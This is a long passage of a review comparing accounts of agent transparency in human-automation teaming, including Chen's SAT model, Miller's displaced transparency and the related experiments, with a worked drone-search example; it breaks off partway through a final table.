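The SAT model takes the idea of three levels from Endsley's theory of situation awareness. It also draws on the belief-desire-intention framework, a way of designing software agents that store their beliefs about the world, their goals and their current plan separately. An agent designed this way already holds much of the information an operator would want to see.

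The model also draws on the work of John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review of trust in automation, who divides what people need to know about automation into purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designer meant the automation to do, and whether people are using it for that. Process is how its algorithm works and whether this suits the task. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process determines whether it only watches an area or can also identify threats within a certain distance. Its performance might be poor on some terrain but good when it marks threats with a laser. Lee proposed in 2012 that operators should be able to see all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm them.

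The table applies the three SAT levels to a planning agent that manages several vehicles and has decided not to send the nearest one.

| Level | What the agent conveys | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | It proposes to send the second-nearest vehicle along a marked route |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considered | The nearest vehicle lacks the sensor that the task needs |
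| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The vehicle will probably arrive in six minutes, but could take ten |

Kilgore and Voshell designed a map for this kind of decision. Vehicles that could reach the target sooner have larger icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the agent passed over a vehicle with a large icon.

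Other researchers use "transparency" for only part of this. Verhagen (2022) calls a robot transparent if it shares what it is doing and explainable if it shares why, so most of SAT level 2 would count as explainability.

The SAT levels resemble Endsley's, but they are kinds of information about an agent, whereas hers are stages of a person's awareness, each building on the one before. An interface can provide one SAT level without another, so Chen and colleagues say that transparency may not need all three. An operator with a few seconds to approve a detour may need only the new route (level 1) and its expected result (level 3). But without the reasoning (level 2), she can't tell that the predicted arrival time depends on an old weather report.

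The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, since a good record can be a reason for choosing a vehicle and a basis for predicting how it will do.

### What became of directability

The 2014 report gives another account of transparency besides the three levels, in its discussion of interface design. Chen and colleagues say there that earlier work had characterised the transparency of automation by four elements, and that an interface should include all of them.

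- Observability is a shared frame of reference for the operator and the automation.
- Directability allows operators to change the automation's assumptions and guide its problem-solving.
- Adaptability means committing resources in stages and keeping options open in case circumstances change.
- Broadening allows operators to compare several solutions by asking "what if".

The three levels cover much of what an operator needs for observability, and they help with broadening if the agent displays more than one plan. They don't cover directability, because an interface could show an agent's plan, reasoning and predictions in full without letting the operator change any of them. Chen and colleagues do assume that operators can intervene, since they want operators to make informed decisions about whether to do so.

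The SAT model did not include directability, but the systems described with it did. In FLEX-IT, a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, a proposed route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid when the operator confirms it. In IMPACT, another project, an operator manages several vehicles by calling "plays", which are ready-made plans that she can adjust.

The model could reasonably specify the information and leave the controls to other guidance. But this fits poorly with the statement that directability promotes transparency, because Chen and colleagues define transparency by what an operator can comprehend. Controls might promote transparency in this sense by helping people learn how an agent reasons. For example, an operator who relaxes a fuel limit and sees the route stay the same learns that the limit wasn't the reason for it. Chen and colleagues don't make this argument, and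 their first experiments couldn't have tested it because participants only watched the agent.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

Those experiments used the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers on foot. It chooses actions such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how each will affect its resources.

In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot through its display while watching a virtual environment for threats. Each person used four displays. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), a later review of the research, describes what each display contained.

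The most basic display showed level 1 information, including the robot's location, goal, resources and surroundings, and its interpretation of what the squad was doing. The next added the main "motivator" behind the robot's actions, such as saving time or conserving resources. Another added predictions, including how long the robot would take to reach its destination and what resources it would use. The fullest display also showed how uncertain the robot's information was.

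The researchers measured situation awareness by asking participants questions about the robot. When the display included predictions, participants predicted what the robot would do next more accurately than with either of the simpler displays, and they understood its reasoning better than when the display gave only its current state and motivator. Awareness of the basic facts was about the same with all four displays, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

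People understood the robot's reasoning better when the display added predictions, which belong to a different level of the model than reasoning does. They may work out an agent's reasons partly from what its plan is expected to lead to. Or the motivator may have added little because the most basic display already indicated the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning.

Trust followed a similar pattern. Participants trusted the robot more when the display included predictions than when it showed only the current state, with or without the motivator. Trust fell slightly when the display added uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant. The review gives an effect size of η² = 0.097, so the choice of display accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in trust ratings.

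The researchers found no difference in workload between the displays, although Chen and colleagues had expected that more information would mean more to read and process. Selkowitz and colleagues did find more "cognitive processing" with the fuller displays, so participants may have done more thinking without finding the task harder.

An earlier experiment with the same robot gave much weaker results. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw the robot's current resources, the second also saw hazards and favourable areas around it, and the third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. On four questions that every group could answer, the groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. A combined statistical test showed a difference among the groups (p = 0.014), but no two groups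 differed significantly from each other.

The trust results were also mixed. On one questionnaire, trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the hazards but no predictions. On another, the displays made no detectable difference. The later experiment had more participants and compared each person with themselves, so it could better detect small effects. Its displays were also different, so the two studies didn't test exactly the same thing.

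Boyce and colleagues also had a problem that matters for interpreting any study of this kind. Three of their eight questions concerned hazards, which the simplest display didn't show. When asked which type of hazard the robot had last passed through, people with that display scored 37%, while the others scored about 80%. The correct answer for people with the simplest display was often "I don't know", and the researchers decided it was unfair to count these questions when comparing all three groups.

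The 2017 experiment may have a milder form of this problem. If a display shows how much battery the robot expects to use, a question about the robot's future state partly tests whether people read the display. A high score is still informative, since the pilots Sarter and Woods studied often failed to take in information that was in front of them. But it doesn't show that people could have predicted what the robot would do in a situation the display didn't cover.

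### What changing the display can show

In these experiments the researchers varied the information on the display and kept the robot the same. This is a strength for testing whether displays matter, because when the same people understand the same robot better with one display than with another, the display is the likely cause.

But the design can't show whether transparency is a property of displays, because it doesn't test the alternatives. No participant worked with a robot that had fewer behaviours or followed more regular rules, so we don't know whether a more predictable machine with a plain display would have done as well. Participants also couldn't redirect the robot. All four displays included the robot's view of what the squad was doing, so comparing them can't show whether this information helped.

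The ASM experiment also left one of the model's claims untested. Chen and colleagues suggested that a plan and its predicted result might sometimes be enough without the reasons. Testing this would require a display with levels 1 and 3 but not level 2. Every display in the experiment that had predictions also had reasons, so we can't tell whether the predictions would have worked as well without the reasons.

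We also can't tell from higher average trust in the ASM whether that trust was calibrated. A better measure is what people do when an agent is right and when it is wrong. This behavior still has to be interpreted carefully, because an operator can rightly reject a recommendation and then replace it with another bad plan. In that case she has judged the agent correctly but doesn't know enough about the situation to do better.

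Experiments for the IMPACT project used a measure of this kind. Participants chose between plans from an agent that sometimes recommended the wrong one. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, people were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels of information, and they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study but added information about uncertainty separately. People again performed best with the most information, but they were slower.

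Information about uncertainty therefore helped people choose between plans, although it hadn't helped people monitor the ASM. We would expect this if its value depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing between two routes can use the information that one forecast is uncertain, while someone who is only monitoring a robot may have no use for it.

### From tool to teammate

Research with a different agent, RoboLeader, showed that more information can also make matters worse. RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, one group received only the recommendation. A second group also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received both of these and the age of the report, such as one hour.

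Giving the reason made participants less likely to accept recommendations complacently and improved their choice of route. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have cleared. Participants who also saw the report's age performed about as badly as those given no reason, and both groups reported more trust in the agent than the group given only the reason. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the effect of the explanations depended on how prone to complacency they considered themselves.

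Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues concluded in 2018 that an agent would need to adjust its information to the person and the situation, which it could do only if the person could communicate with it. They also expected agents to learn more from people and make more of the decisions. It may be enough for an operator to understand a tool that carries out fixed functions, but an agent that shares decisions as a teammate also has to understand what the operator is trying to do.

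In one example, an agent plans around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. Because the agent displays its reasoning, she can see that it is still using that constraint. With a one-way display she can only reject the plan, but two-way communication lets her tell the agent to drop the constraint and plan again.

The revised SAT model therefore adds teamwork and two-way transparency, in which the human and the agent each make their state, intent and reasoning known to the other. Both share their goals, reasoning and predictions for their individual and joint tasks. They also keep each other informed about who is responsible for what, an element taken from Lyons's teamwork model.

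The revised model also describes how the three levels affect one another over time. Suppose a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Its choice to go to the tree first determines which obstacles it has to consider and what it predicts. If something blocks its way, its prediction changes. It uses what it has learned to plan a better route to the sign, but gets stuck in mud. When it detects that its progress doesn't match its prediction, it makes getting out its new goal. An operator who last looked at the display when the vehicle was heading for the tree would now be wrong about its goal, its reasons and its likely arrival.

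This version of the model again includes directability. The human has a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions and can step in at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a prediction. Each part of the display is meant to support "tweaking", so that an operator who sees a mistaken assumption can fix it there. The agent can influence the human's decisions by informing her, but only the human has the privileged loop, so the partnership is less symmetrical than in Coactive Design.

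Two-way communication also fits poorly with the original definition of transparency. Chen and colleagues had treated transparency as a property of the interface, distinct from the operator's situation awareness. Holder and colleagues, drawing on later work by Chen, define two-way transparency as the ability of humans and agents to access information about the team, understand it and project its implications. This makes transparency an ability of the team members, which is hard to tell apart from situation awareness that both humans and agents have.

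In 2018 much of the revised model was still a proposal.

| Part of the revised model | What the researchers had built | What the experiments tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent shows its goals, reasoning and predictions | Displays in all three projects | Whether more of this information helped |
| The agent shows what it thinks the human is doing | The ASM's display of the squad's actions | Nothing separately, since all four displays included it |
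| The human changes the agent's constraints or asks for its reasons | Controls in the IMPACT system for trained military users | Not part of the experiments with students |
| The human explains her own goals and reasoning | A chat box suggested for the IMPACT simulation, not yet built | Nothing |

The experiments also provided little evidence about how understanding develops during a mission. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, acknowledge that the SAT studies measured "static decisions", in which no trial depended on the ones before. The main reason for revising the model was that plans, reasons and predictions keep changing, and the existing evidence didn't cover those changes.

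### Tests of two-way communication

Some of the same researchers later studied two-way communication between people and a robot. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), 32 participants worked with a simulated robot that searched a building while the participants watched the surrounding area. The display showed the robot's goal, its priority and what it expected to lose, and below this the robot's understanding of the participant's goal, priority and potential loss. When the robot identified someone in the area, it could ask whether its assessment was right. If the participant said no, the robot offered a list of possible explanations to choose from.

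This study is much closer to the revised model than the ASM experiment was, but it doesn't test whether two-way communication is better than one-way. The researchers compared directive communication with a more tactful, nondirective style, at high and low workloads. Workload affected participants' performance more than the robot's communication style did.

In a journal version of the study by Wright, eye-tracking indicated that people with the nondirective robot had a higher workload, although they didn't report one. This is a reason for caution about Boyce and colleagues' finding that fuller displays didn't increase workload, because that finding relied on questionnaires.

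Lakhmani's experiment comes closer to the missing comparison. Participants missed more targets with robots that asked questions than with robots that only gave information. Two-way communication takes up the operator's time, and its benefit has to be large enough to justify that time.

People may also not use two-way communication when it is available. Wright and colleagues recount an experiment by Fong in which a person guided a robot through a crowded area and each could question the other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, though some finished what they were doing first. None of the participants asked it anything. They thought they could tell how the robot was doing by watching it, and some turned out to have mistaken ideas about how it worked. People who wrongly think they understand a robot have no reason to question it, even if the interface makes asking easy.

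### Agents without a theory of mind

Barnes and colleagues doubt that better interfaces will be enough. People in a good team often coordinate without saying anything because each can anticipate what the others know and need. This relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts, intentions and feelings to oneself and others. In 2019 Barnes and colleagues concluded that agents lacked this ability and so had trouble anticipating what information people needed and what they would do next. In their view, humans and agents could not communicate like a human team on a complex, uncertain mission without progress in language processing, explainable AI and the study of people. They therefore call the human team an imperfect metaphor for people working with agents.

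The part of this conclusion about language is now dated. For example, they note that a robot told to "put a glass of water down" has to know not to drop it or leave it on the floor. They considered voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa too limited for serious collaboration. Large language models can now interpret most requests of this kind and hold a long conversation about a plan, so understanding ordinary language is a much smaller obstacle for agents than it was in 2019.

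The other part is knowing what to tell a partner, and when, without being asked. A language model can converse fluently and still lack this skill. It might correctly explain what a character in a story doesn't know, yet fail to detect that its own user hasn't seen an important message. One engineer's complaint that recent AI agents make every request with the same urgency describes a failure of this kind. But we can't judge from that anecdote, or from a conclusion from 2019, how well the best current models can do it. A convincing test would put a language-model agent in a team whose situation keeps changing, and measure whether it volunteers what its busy partner needs and keeps the rest for later.

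Barnes and colleagues think an agent can be useful before it has a human-like mind. They describe software called PsychSim, which gives agents simple models of what other agents want and believe. Wang and colleagues used it in a robot that made recommendations on a reconnaissance mission. People trusted the robot as long as it could explain itself, even though it was sometimes wrong. Their trust alone doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

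The IMPACT planner uses a simpler method. The operator states her priorities, such as speed or the choice of sensors, and the agent shows how well each of its plans meets them. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that falls behind schedule on its way to watch a bridge, just as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the priority of timeliness and let the agent plan again, or suggest sending a drone and let the agent work out the consequences.

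The agent doesn't have to infer what the operator is thinking, because she has specified her priorities, and she can see how the plan reflects them. This works only for priorities the designers included. If she wants to avoid the bridge's east side because a school is letting out, and the planner has no setting for that, she has to notice the omission and choose the route by hand.

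## Miller's proposal to move transparency before and after the task

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher who studies how people delegate work to automation, thinks operators can learn much of what they need to know about an agent outside the busy period when it is acting. He calls this displaced transparency. For example, an operator who gives the IMPACT planner her priorities knows something about its plans before she reads any of them.

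### The argument from attention

Miller's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Organisations often introduce automation so that people can do more with the time and attention they have.
2. An operator who takes in what an agent is doing, and why, spends attention that she could have given to other work.
3. If the agent conveys all of this while it acts, following it uses up the attention that the automation was meant to save.
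4. So an agent that is to save its operator work cannot convey everything about itself while it acts.

If an operator needs five seconds to see what a vehicle is doing and why, checking twelve vehicles once a minute would take all her time. Checking three would take a quarter of it, which might be worthwhile. The argument therefore counts against full real-time transparency for a busy operator, but not against every display. Miller adds that real-time information is sometimes impossible to provide, for instance when an enemy jams the radio or a spacecraft is too far away for timely messages.

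Miller proposes moving much of the information to quieter periods before and after the task. Beforehand, people can learn about an agent through training, planning and briefings. Explanations and debriefings afterwards come too late to correct that task but help with the next one. Lyons also wanted training to teach people general knowledge about a robot. Miller goes further by including what the agent will do on a particular mission.

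### A plan agreed in advance

Miller's example is a reconnaissance mission. A supervisor and an agent agree that the agent will spend the first hour travelling to an area and the second hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it will stay and monitor the target for another hour. Otherwise it will head for its exit point. The table shows what the supervisor, knowing this plan, can conclude from very short messages.

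| Time | Message | What the supervisor can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 minutes | None | The agent is on its way to the search area and will start searching in 15 minutes |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | It has found a target | It will stay after the second hour |
| 2 hours 10 minutes | It is monitoring | It found a target during the search |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | It has a fuel leak | It will have to stop monitoring early, and she knows roughly how far it has to travel home |

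At 45 minutes, the supervisor knows without looking at a screen what the agent is doing, why, and what comes next, which covers all three SAT levels. Someone who hadn't seen the plan would need the agent to tell them all this, and even a report of a headwind would mean little. The plan also makes questions more efficient. If she asks why the agent is monitoring, her question shows that she missed the report of the target.

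Miller's proposal changes the definition of transparency. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of an interface, so an agent that displays almost nothing is not very transparent. Miller accepts their list of what the operator should comprehend, but thinks the word "interface" puts too much emphasis on the time of action. He cares about whether the supervisor and the agent have similar models of the mission when something happens. This is close to common ground in joint-activity theory, which also depends partly on what the partners knew beforehand.

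Miller explains how this could work using an idea from Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti and their colleagues, who study automated planning. They treat explanation as "model reconciliation". A person needs an explanation when her model of the task differs from the machine's, and the explanation should address that difference. They contrast this with "soliloquy", which the National Academies committee describes as a long account of the system's entire thought process. Planning and debriefing reconcile the models in advance, so there is less to explain during the task.

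### When silence misleads

Miller accepts that the supervisor will be wrong about the state of the mission if the agent departs from the plan and can't report it. If she hears nothing at 45 minutes, the agent could be on schedule or could have crashed. An occasional confirmation would help her tell the two apart.

A harder problem is that people ask for explanations only when they suspect a mismatch. Miller notes that they may not ask if they wrongly assume that their models agree. Klein and colleagues called this sequence the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. A prior plan may make it more likely, because it gives the supervisor good reason to assume agreement.

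In Sarter and Woods's simulator, the pilots and the automation began with the same altitude limits, but when the runway changed, the automation deleted them as part of normal processing. An agent that reports only deviations from a plan must be able to recognise what its partner would count as a deviation.

Miller warns that planning and debriefing can lead to groupthink, or to "normalization of deviance", in which a team gradually accepts departures from safe practice. A crew that has heard a plausible explanation for the same odd behaviour after each of five missions may not question it on the sixth.

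### The case for real-time display

The National Academies committee recorded a direct disagreement in 2022 about when to provide transparency, and called for research to settle it. Endsley's argument, also made in a US Air Force report, is that systems that learn make real-time displays more important because operators' mental models go out of date. Miller's opposing argument, that transparency should move to before and after the task, is based on operators' attention.

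Although the committee favoured real-time displays when time is short, it agreed with Miller that people generally can't absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. They disagreed about whether a display can convey enough in a form that is quick to read. The committee quotes a description of display transparency as supporting awareness "without becoming overloaded". This is a sensible goal, but the description doesn't show that designers can meet it for every task.

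Time pressure supports Miller's proposal when the agent acts faster than anyone could respond. An operator can't use a live explanation to stop an action that ends before she can read it. If she had learned the rules for such actions beforehand, she could have set limits on them. But when she has 30 seconds to approve or reject a recommendation, she needs facts about the present case that no briefing could have contained, so a short display is worth the attention it takes.

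The agent's stability matters too, since what an operator learned in training may no longer hold after developers retrain the agent. Holder and colleagues point out that understanding between people and agents can break down as well as grow over the life of a technology. A briefing can cover changes the developers know about, such as a new way of ranking routes, but not changes that nobody has noticed or that occur during the mission. Even a stable agent may meet conditions that the planners didn't foresee.

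Miller's approach also requires a chance to plan or rehearse. A crew that works with the same agent every week can build a detailed model of it, and each debriefing improves the next plan. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot for the first time has had no briefing, so the robot has to make its intentions clear during the encounter.

These conditions suggest dividing the information by how long it stays true. Training can cover most of an agent's purpose, rules and usual weaknesses, and a briefing can cover the plan for the day. The operator has to learn of the agent's position, faults and any change of plan while they matter. But an operator can forget a weakness she learned about months earlier, so the display may need to show it again when it becomes relevant.

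### Evidence on information before and after the task

Much of the support for displaced transparency comes from research on human teams. Miller cites findings that high-performing teams often communicated less during their work than less well-integrated teams, and he suggests that training together had already aligned their mental models. He also cites Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis of debriefings, which covered 46 samples and 2,136 people. On average, teams and individuals who debriefed were about 25% more effective than control groups (d = 0.67). This is good evidence that debriefing helps people, but they may not gain as much from debriefing with a machine, which may be unable to describe its own decisions accurately or to use the crew's advice.

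Some research on automation already counts information given before the task as transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that included instructions about an aid's algorithms alongside displays of raw data and confidence ratings. Transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. These results are pooled, so they don't show whether instructions given beforehand could replace a display.

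In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment that would address that question more directly. They were working on a system that helps military crews defend against small drones. It proposes responses, and under some conditions it can act without waiting for the operator. They report that these automatic actions can confuse operators who don't know which conditions allow them. The system also doesn't explain why a response is unavailable.

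The proposal is to give crews information about the system in four phases: training, briefing, the mission and the debriefing. Training would happen once, and the other three phases would repeat. As crews gained experience, the display might need to show only critical clarifications. A proposed experiment would compare six groups.

| Group | Training | Briefing | Mission | Debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
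| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the phase includes the extra transparency information. Group 3 is closest to Miller's proposal, since its members would learn about the system before and after each mission but not during it. If they did nearly as well as group 5 and much better than group 6, that would support his proposal. The design has no group that gets the information only during the mission, so it couldn't show how a good display performs on its own.

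Barber and colleagues also point out that some information, such as a vehicle's fuel level, is both part of transparency and necessary for the task. Removing it would make the mission harder for reasons unrelated to understanding the agent. They therefore suggest varying information about the system's underlying principles, which an operator can do without for a while. Their paper presents the design but no results, and they say that earlier work had not evaluated transparency outside the mission phase.

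### Letting operators choose

A designer might try to avoid the dispute by letting operators keep the display simple when they are busy and ask for more information when they are unsure. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with students. Participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from a system that recommended the right one 80% of the time.

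The low-transparency display showed how heavily the system weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the system rated better on each of these, how it had calculated the scores, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. When the system was wrong, a careful participant could use the high-transparency display to find the missing or miscalculated factor.

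In the first experiment, 73 participants completed 100 missions with an assigned display, half with low transparency and half with high in mixed order, and 50 missions on which they could choose. Before each mission, they had six seconds to look over the conditions. They then rated the mission's difficulty and, if they had a choice, picked a display. They picked high transparency on 39% of the missions where they could choose, mostly those they considered harder, and 12 participants never picked it.

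Having a choice did not make participants better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. They accepted 91% of good recommendations when they had a choice, compared with 92% when they always had high transparency and 88% when they always had low. In a block of 50 missions with 40 good recommendations, the gap between 88% and 92% is fewer than two decisions. Participants also didn't get better at rejecting bad recommendations, and they reported a higher workload when they had a choice.

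This was a weak test of giving participants a choice, because high transparency hadn't improved overall accuracy even when everyone received it. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview had reduced the benefit of the high-transparency display, or that mixing the displays had kept participants from learning to use it. If the preview was responsible, the result fits Miller's idea that earlier information can reduce the need for later information. But the preview showed only the mission's conditions, not how the system reasoned about them.

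In the second experiment, 88 new participants had no preview and used each arrangement for a separate block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, they could switch to high transparency at any time. They switched on 43% of missions, and 21 participants never switched. Having a choice again did not reliably improve accuracy over either fixed display. Participants trusted the system more when they had a choice than when they had only low transparency, but this doesn't show that their trust was better calibrated.

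Practice may have mattered more than choice. Among participants who used a fixed display in the last block, those with high transparency distinguished good advice from bad better than those with low transparency. There was no such difference in the first block. People may need to learn how to read a detailed display before it helps them. If so, training would be needed to make the display useful and could not replace it.

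People differ in how much they use the option to see more. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vered and colleagues in which participants requested more information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy, though the time saved may have come from skipping steps. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports a related result, that operators performed better when the level of automation was preassigned than when they could choose it. It advises engineers that the control people want may differ from what they need.

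### Does more information cost attention?

Some findings appear to contradict Miller's premise that following an agent takes attention. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their two experiments with four earlier ones from the same research programme, high transparency was associated with faster correct decisions and lower reported workload. It also improved overall accuracy by helping people accept good advice, but it did not help them reject bad advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues also found that people decided faster and reported less workload with a high amount of additional information than with a medium amount.

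A possible explanation is that the fuller display saved the participants some work. They had to choose a vehicle on every mission, and without that display they had to work out for themselves how rain or other conditions affected each vehicle. Reading the system's calculations could be quicker, especially for someone who didn't check them. In Miller's example, by contrast, the agent is already carrying out the mission, so following its reasons adds to the supervisor's work.

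Miller also objects that transparency studies have rarely examined workload when operators are overloaded and short of time, and that they often rely on coarse questionnaires. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier studies, transparency did not appear to offset the loss of accuracy caused by high time pressure or by other tasks. A fairer test of Miller's premise would give operators demanding work of their own while the agent acts, and measure how much of it they miss when they stop to read the agent's display.

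## One drone mission under each account

Miller, Endsley and the other researchers mostly argue from different examples, so it is hard to tell where they disagree about transparency and where they are just thinking of different machines. Applying each account to the same drone mission makes the disagreements easier to see.

The mission comes from Lyons, who imagines a robot that has to fly higher because of hostilities in the area, even though its sensors work less well at that height. He gives no figures, so I invented the ones here. A drone is searching a valley for a missing vehicle. If the vehicle is there, the drone has a 0.9 chance of detecting it from its normal height. A threat on the ground makes the drone climb, and the chance falls to 0.6. The drone never reports a vehicle that isn't there.

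The table shows what each account requires of the operator. Only Lyons discussed this case, so the other rows apply the researchers' general requirements to it.

| Account | See during the flight | Know beforehand | Be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint-activity theory | The climb, and how it affects the search | That the drone will interrupt its search to avoid threats | Redirect the drone while it is searching |
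| Coactive Design | The lower detection rate, if she can help make up for it | That the drone will always report a climb | Send help, and answer if the drone asks for it |
| Endsley's guidance | The drone's height, its confidence in its results and when it will descend | How height affects the sensors | Command the drone, though this is a separate principle |
| Robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency | The threat, the weaker sensors and who is now responsible for which task | Whether the drone puts its own safety before the search | Change how autonomously the drone operates |
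| SAT model, 2014 | That it is climbing (level 1), because of a threat (level 2), and now has a 0.6 chance of detection (level 3) | Nothing specific | Nothing specific in the three levels |
| Revised SAT model, 2018 | The same, and what the drone takes her goals to be | Nothing specific | Correct the drone's information or priorities and have it plan again |
| Miller's displaced transparency | A short message that the drone has climbed | The agreed plan, including when the drone will climb and what that does to detection | Settle the plan in advance |

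Some of these differences come from assumptions about who does the work. In Coactive Design, the operator needs the detection rate because she can act on it. If the drone could summon a second drone by itself, she might not need the rate during the flight, but a full SAT display would show it anyway. Miller's version works best if the planners expected a threat.

Most of the rows also depend on someone knowing how much worse the sensors are at the new height. If the developers tested them only at the normal height, the drone might keep reporting a 0.9 chance of detection, and even the fullest display would show that incorrect figure.

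### What directability adds

Suppose the display shows that the detection rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, so the drone now misses the vehicle 40% of the time instead of 10%. Displaying the rate doesn't reduce the misses, but it lets the operator see that an empty search is now weaker evidence that the vehicle isn't there.

Suppose the operator initially thought there was an even chance that the vehicle was in the valley. After an empty search, the chance that it is there equals the probability that it was there and the drone missed it, divided by the total probability of an empty search. For a search from the greater height, this is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. From the normal height, it is about 9%. An operator who doesn't know that the drone climbed might therefore call off the search at about three times the risk she thinks she is taking.

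Suppose she can also send a second drone at the same height. If the two drones' detections are independent, the probability that both miss the vehicle is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is much lower than the 0.4 for one drone at that height, but still higher than the 0.1 for one drone at the normal height.

Johnson and colleagues write that a fully defined interdependence relationship includes both the reason for it and the remedy. Here the display gives the operator the reason to help, and the second drone is the remedy. The remedy also creates new work, because someone has to keep the two drones from colliding.

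The drones' detections may not be independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the vehicle is under cloud that no drone can see through from that height, and each drone detects a vehicle in the clear 80% of the time. One drone still has an overall detection rate of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. But the probability that both drones miss the vehicle is now 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28, and adding more drones at that height could not reduce the probability that they all miss it below 0.25. An operator who sees only the detection rate can't tell whether the drones are likely to miss the vehicle together. She needs to know why the sensors are doing worse, because if the reason is cloud, a ground party may be more useful than another drone.

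If she has only one drone, she could order it back down. Suppose this carries a 20% chance of losing the drone before it can report. It would still find the vehicle 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, compared with 60% from the greater height. Whether this is worth the risk depends on who is in the vehicle, and the drone may not have that information.

Directability is of little use without observability. An operator who doesn't know the drone has climbed has no reason to send a second drone, so the miss rate stays at 0.4.

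### Four questions that divide the accounts

The accounts also differ on what is transparent, which way the information goes, when it arrives, and whether transparency includes control. Joint-activity theory and Coactive Design offer requirements for a good partner rather than a definition of transparency, so their rows describe those requirements.

| Account | What it belongs to | Direction | Timing | Control |
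| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint-activity theory | The relationship | Both ways | Before and during the task | Equally important |
| Coactive Design | The relationship | Both ways | Mainly during the task | One of the three requirements |
| Endsley's guidance | The system by definition, though most of the advice concerns the display | Mainly machine to person | During the task, with explanations usually afterwards | A separate principle |
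| Robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency | The relationship | Mainly robot to person, including what it knows about the person | Before, during or after the task | Useful, but not part of the definition |
| SAT model, 2014 | The interface | Agent to person | During the task | Said to promote transparency, but missing from the three levels |
| Revised SAT model, 2018 | The relationship | Both ways | During the task | Included |
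| Miller's displaced transparency | The relationship, as a match between two models of the mission | Both ways during planning | Mainly before and after the task | Exercised in advance through the plan |

Where a team locates transparency affects what it tries to fix. Suppose the operator calls off the search too early because she doesn't know that the drone climbed. A team that locates transparency in the interface will add the drone's height and detection rate to the display. A team that locates it in the system might give the drone a simpler rule for climbing. A team that locates it in the relationship between the operator and the drone may conclude that the two never settled what the drone should do under threat. A project could adopt all three remedies, but a limited budget may force a choice.

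The questions about direction and control are connected. Suppose the operator hears by radio that the threat has gone. If information only goes from the drone to her, she can see that it is avoiding a threat that no longer exists, but she can't tell it so. If she can tell it, and it acts on that information, it will descend and its detection rate will return to 0.9. She will have redirected the drone without giving it an order, so an account in which the agent learns from the operator and acts on what it learns already includes some control.

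Researchers working on the Autonomous Squad Member planned to support two-way transparency by adding controls to the robot's "transparency module", according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. For example, the controls would let a soldier change the priority of the robot's constraints.

*Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) lists Coactive Design as a transparency framework alongside the SAT model and Lyons's work, and notes that Coactive Design includes directability. But the same slides still define agent transparency as a quality of an interface. By that definition, a button for sending a second drone doesn't make the first drone more transparent.

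### Cases that separate the three readings

Each of the four drones in this table is transparent under at least one of the three readings of transparency but not under all of them. This makes them more useful for choosing between the readings than a well-designed drone that satisfies all three or a badly designed one that fails them all.

| Drone | Information on a display | Predictability | Mutual understanding |
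| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displays everything but climbs and descends erratically | Yes | No | No |
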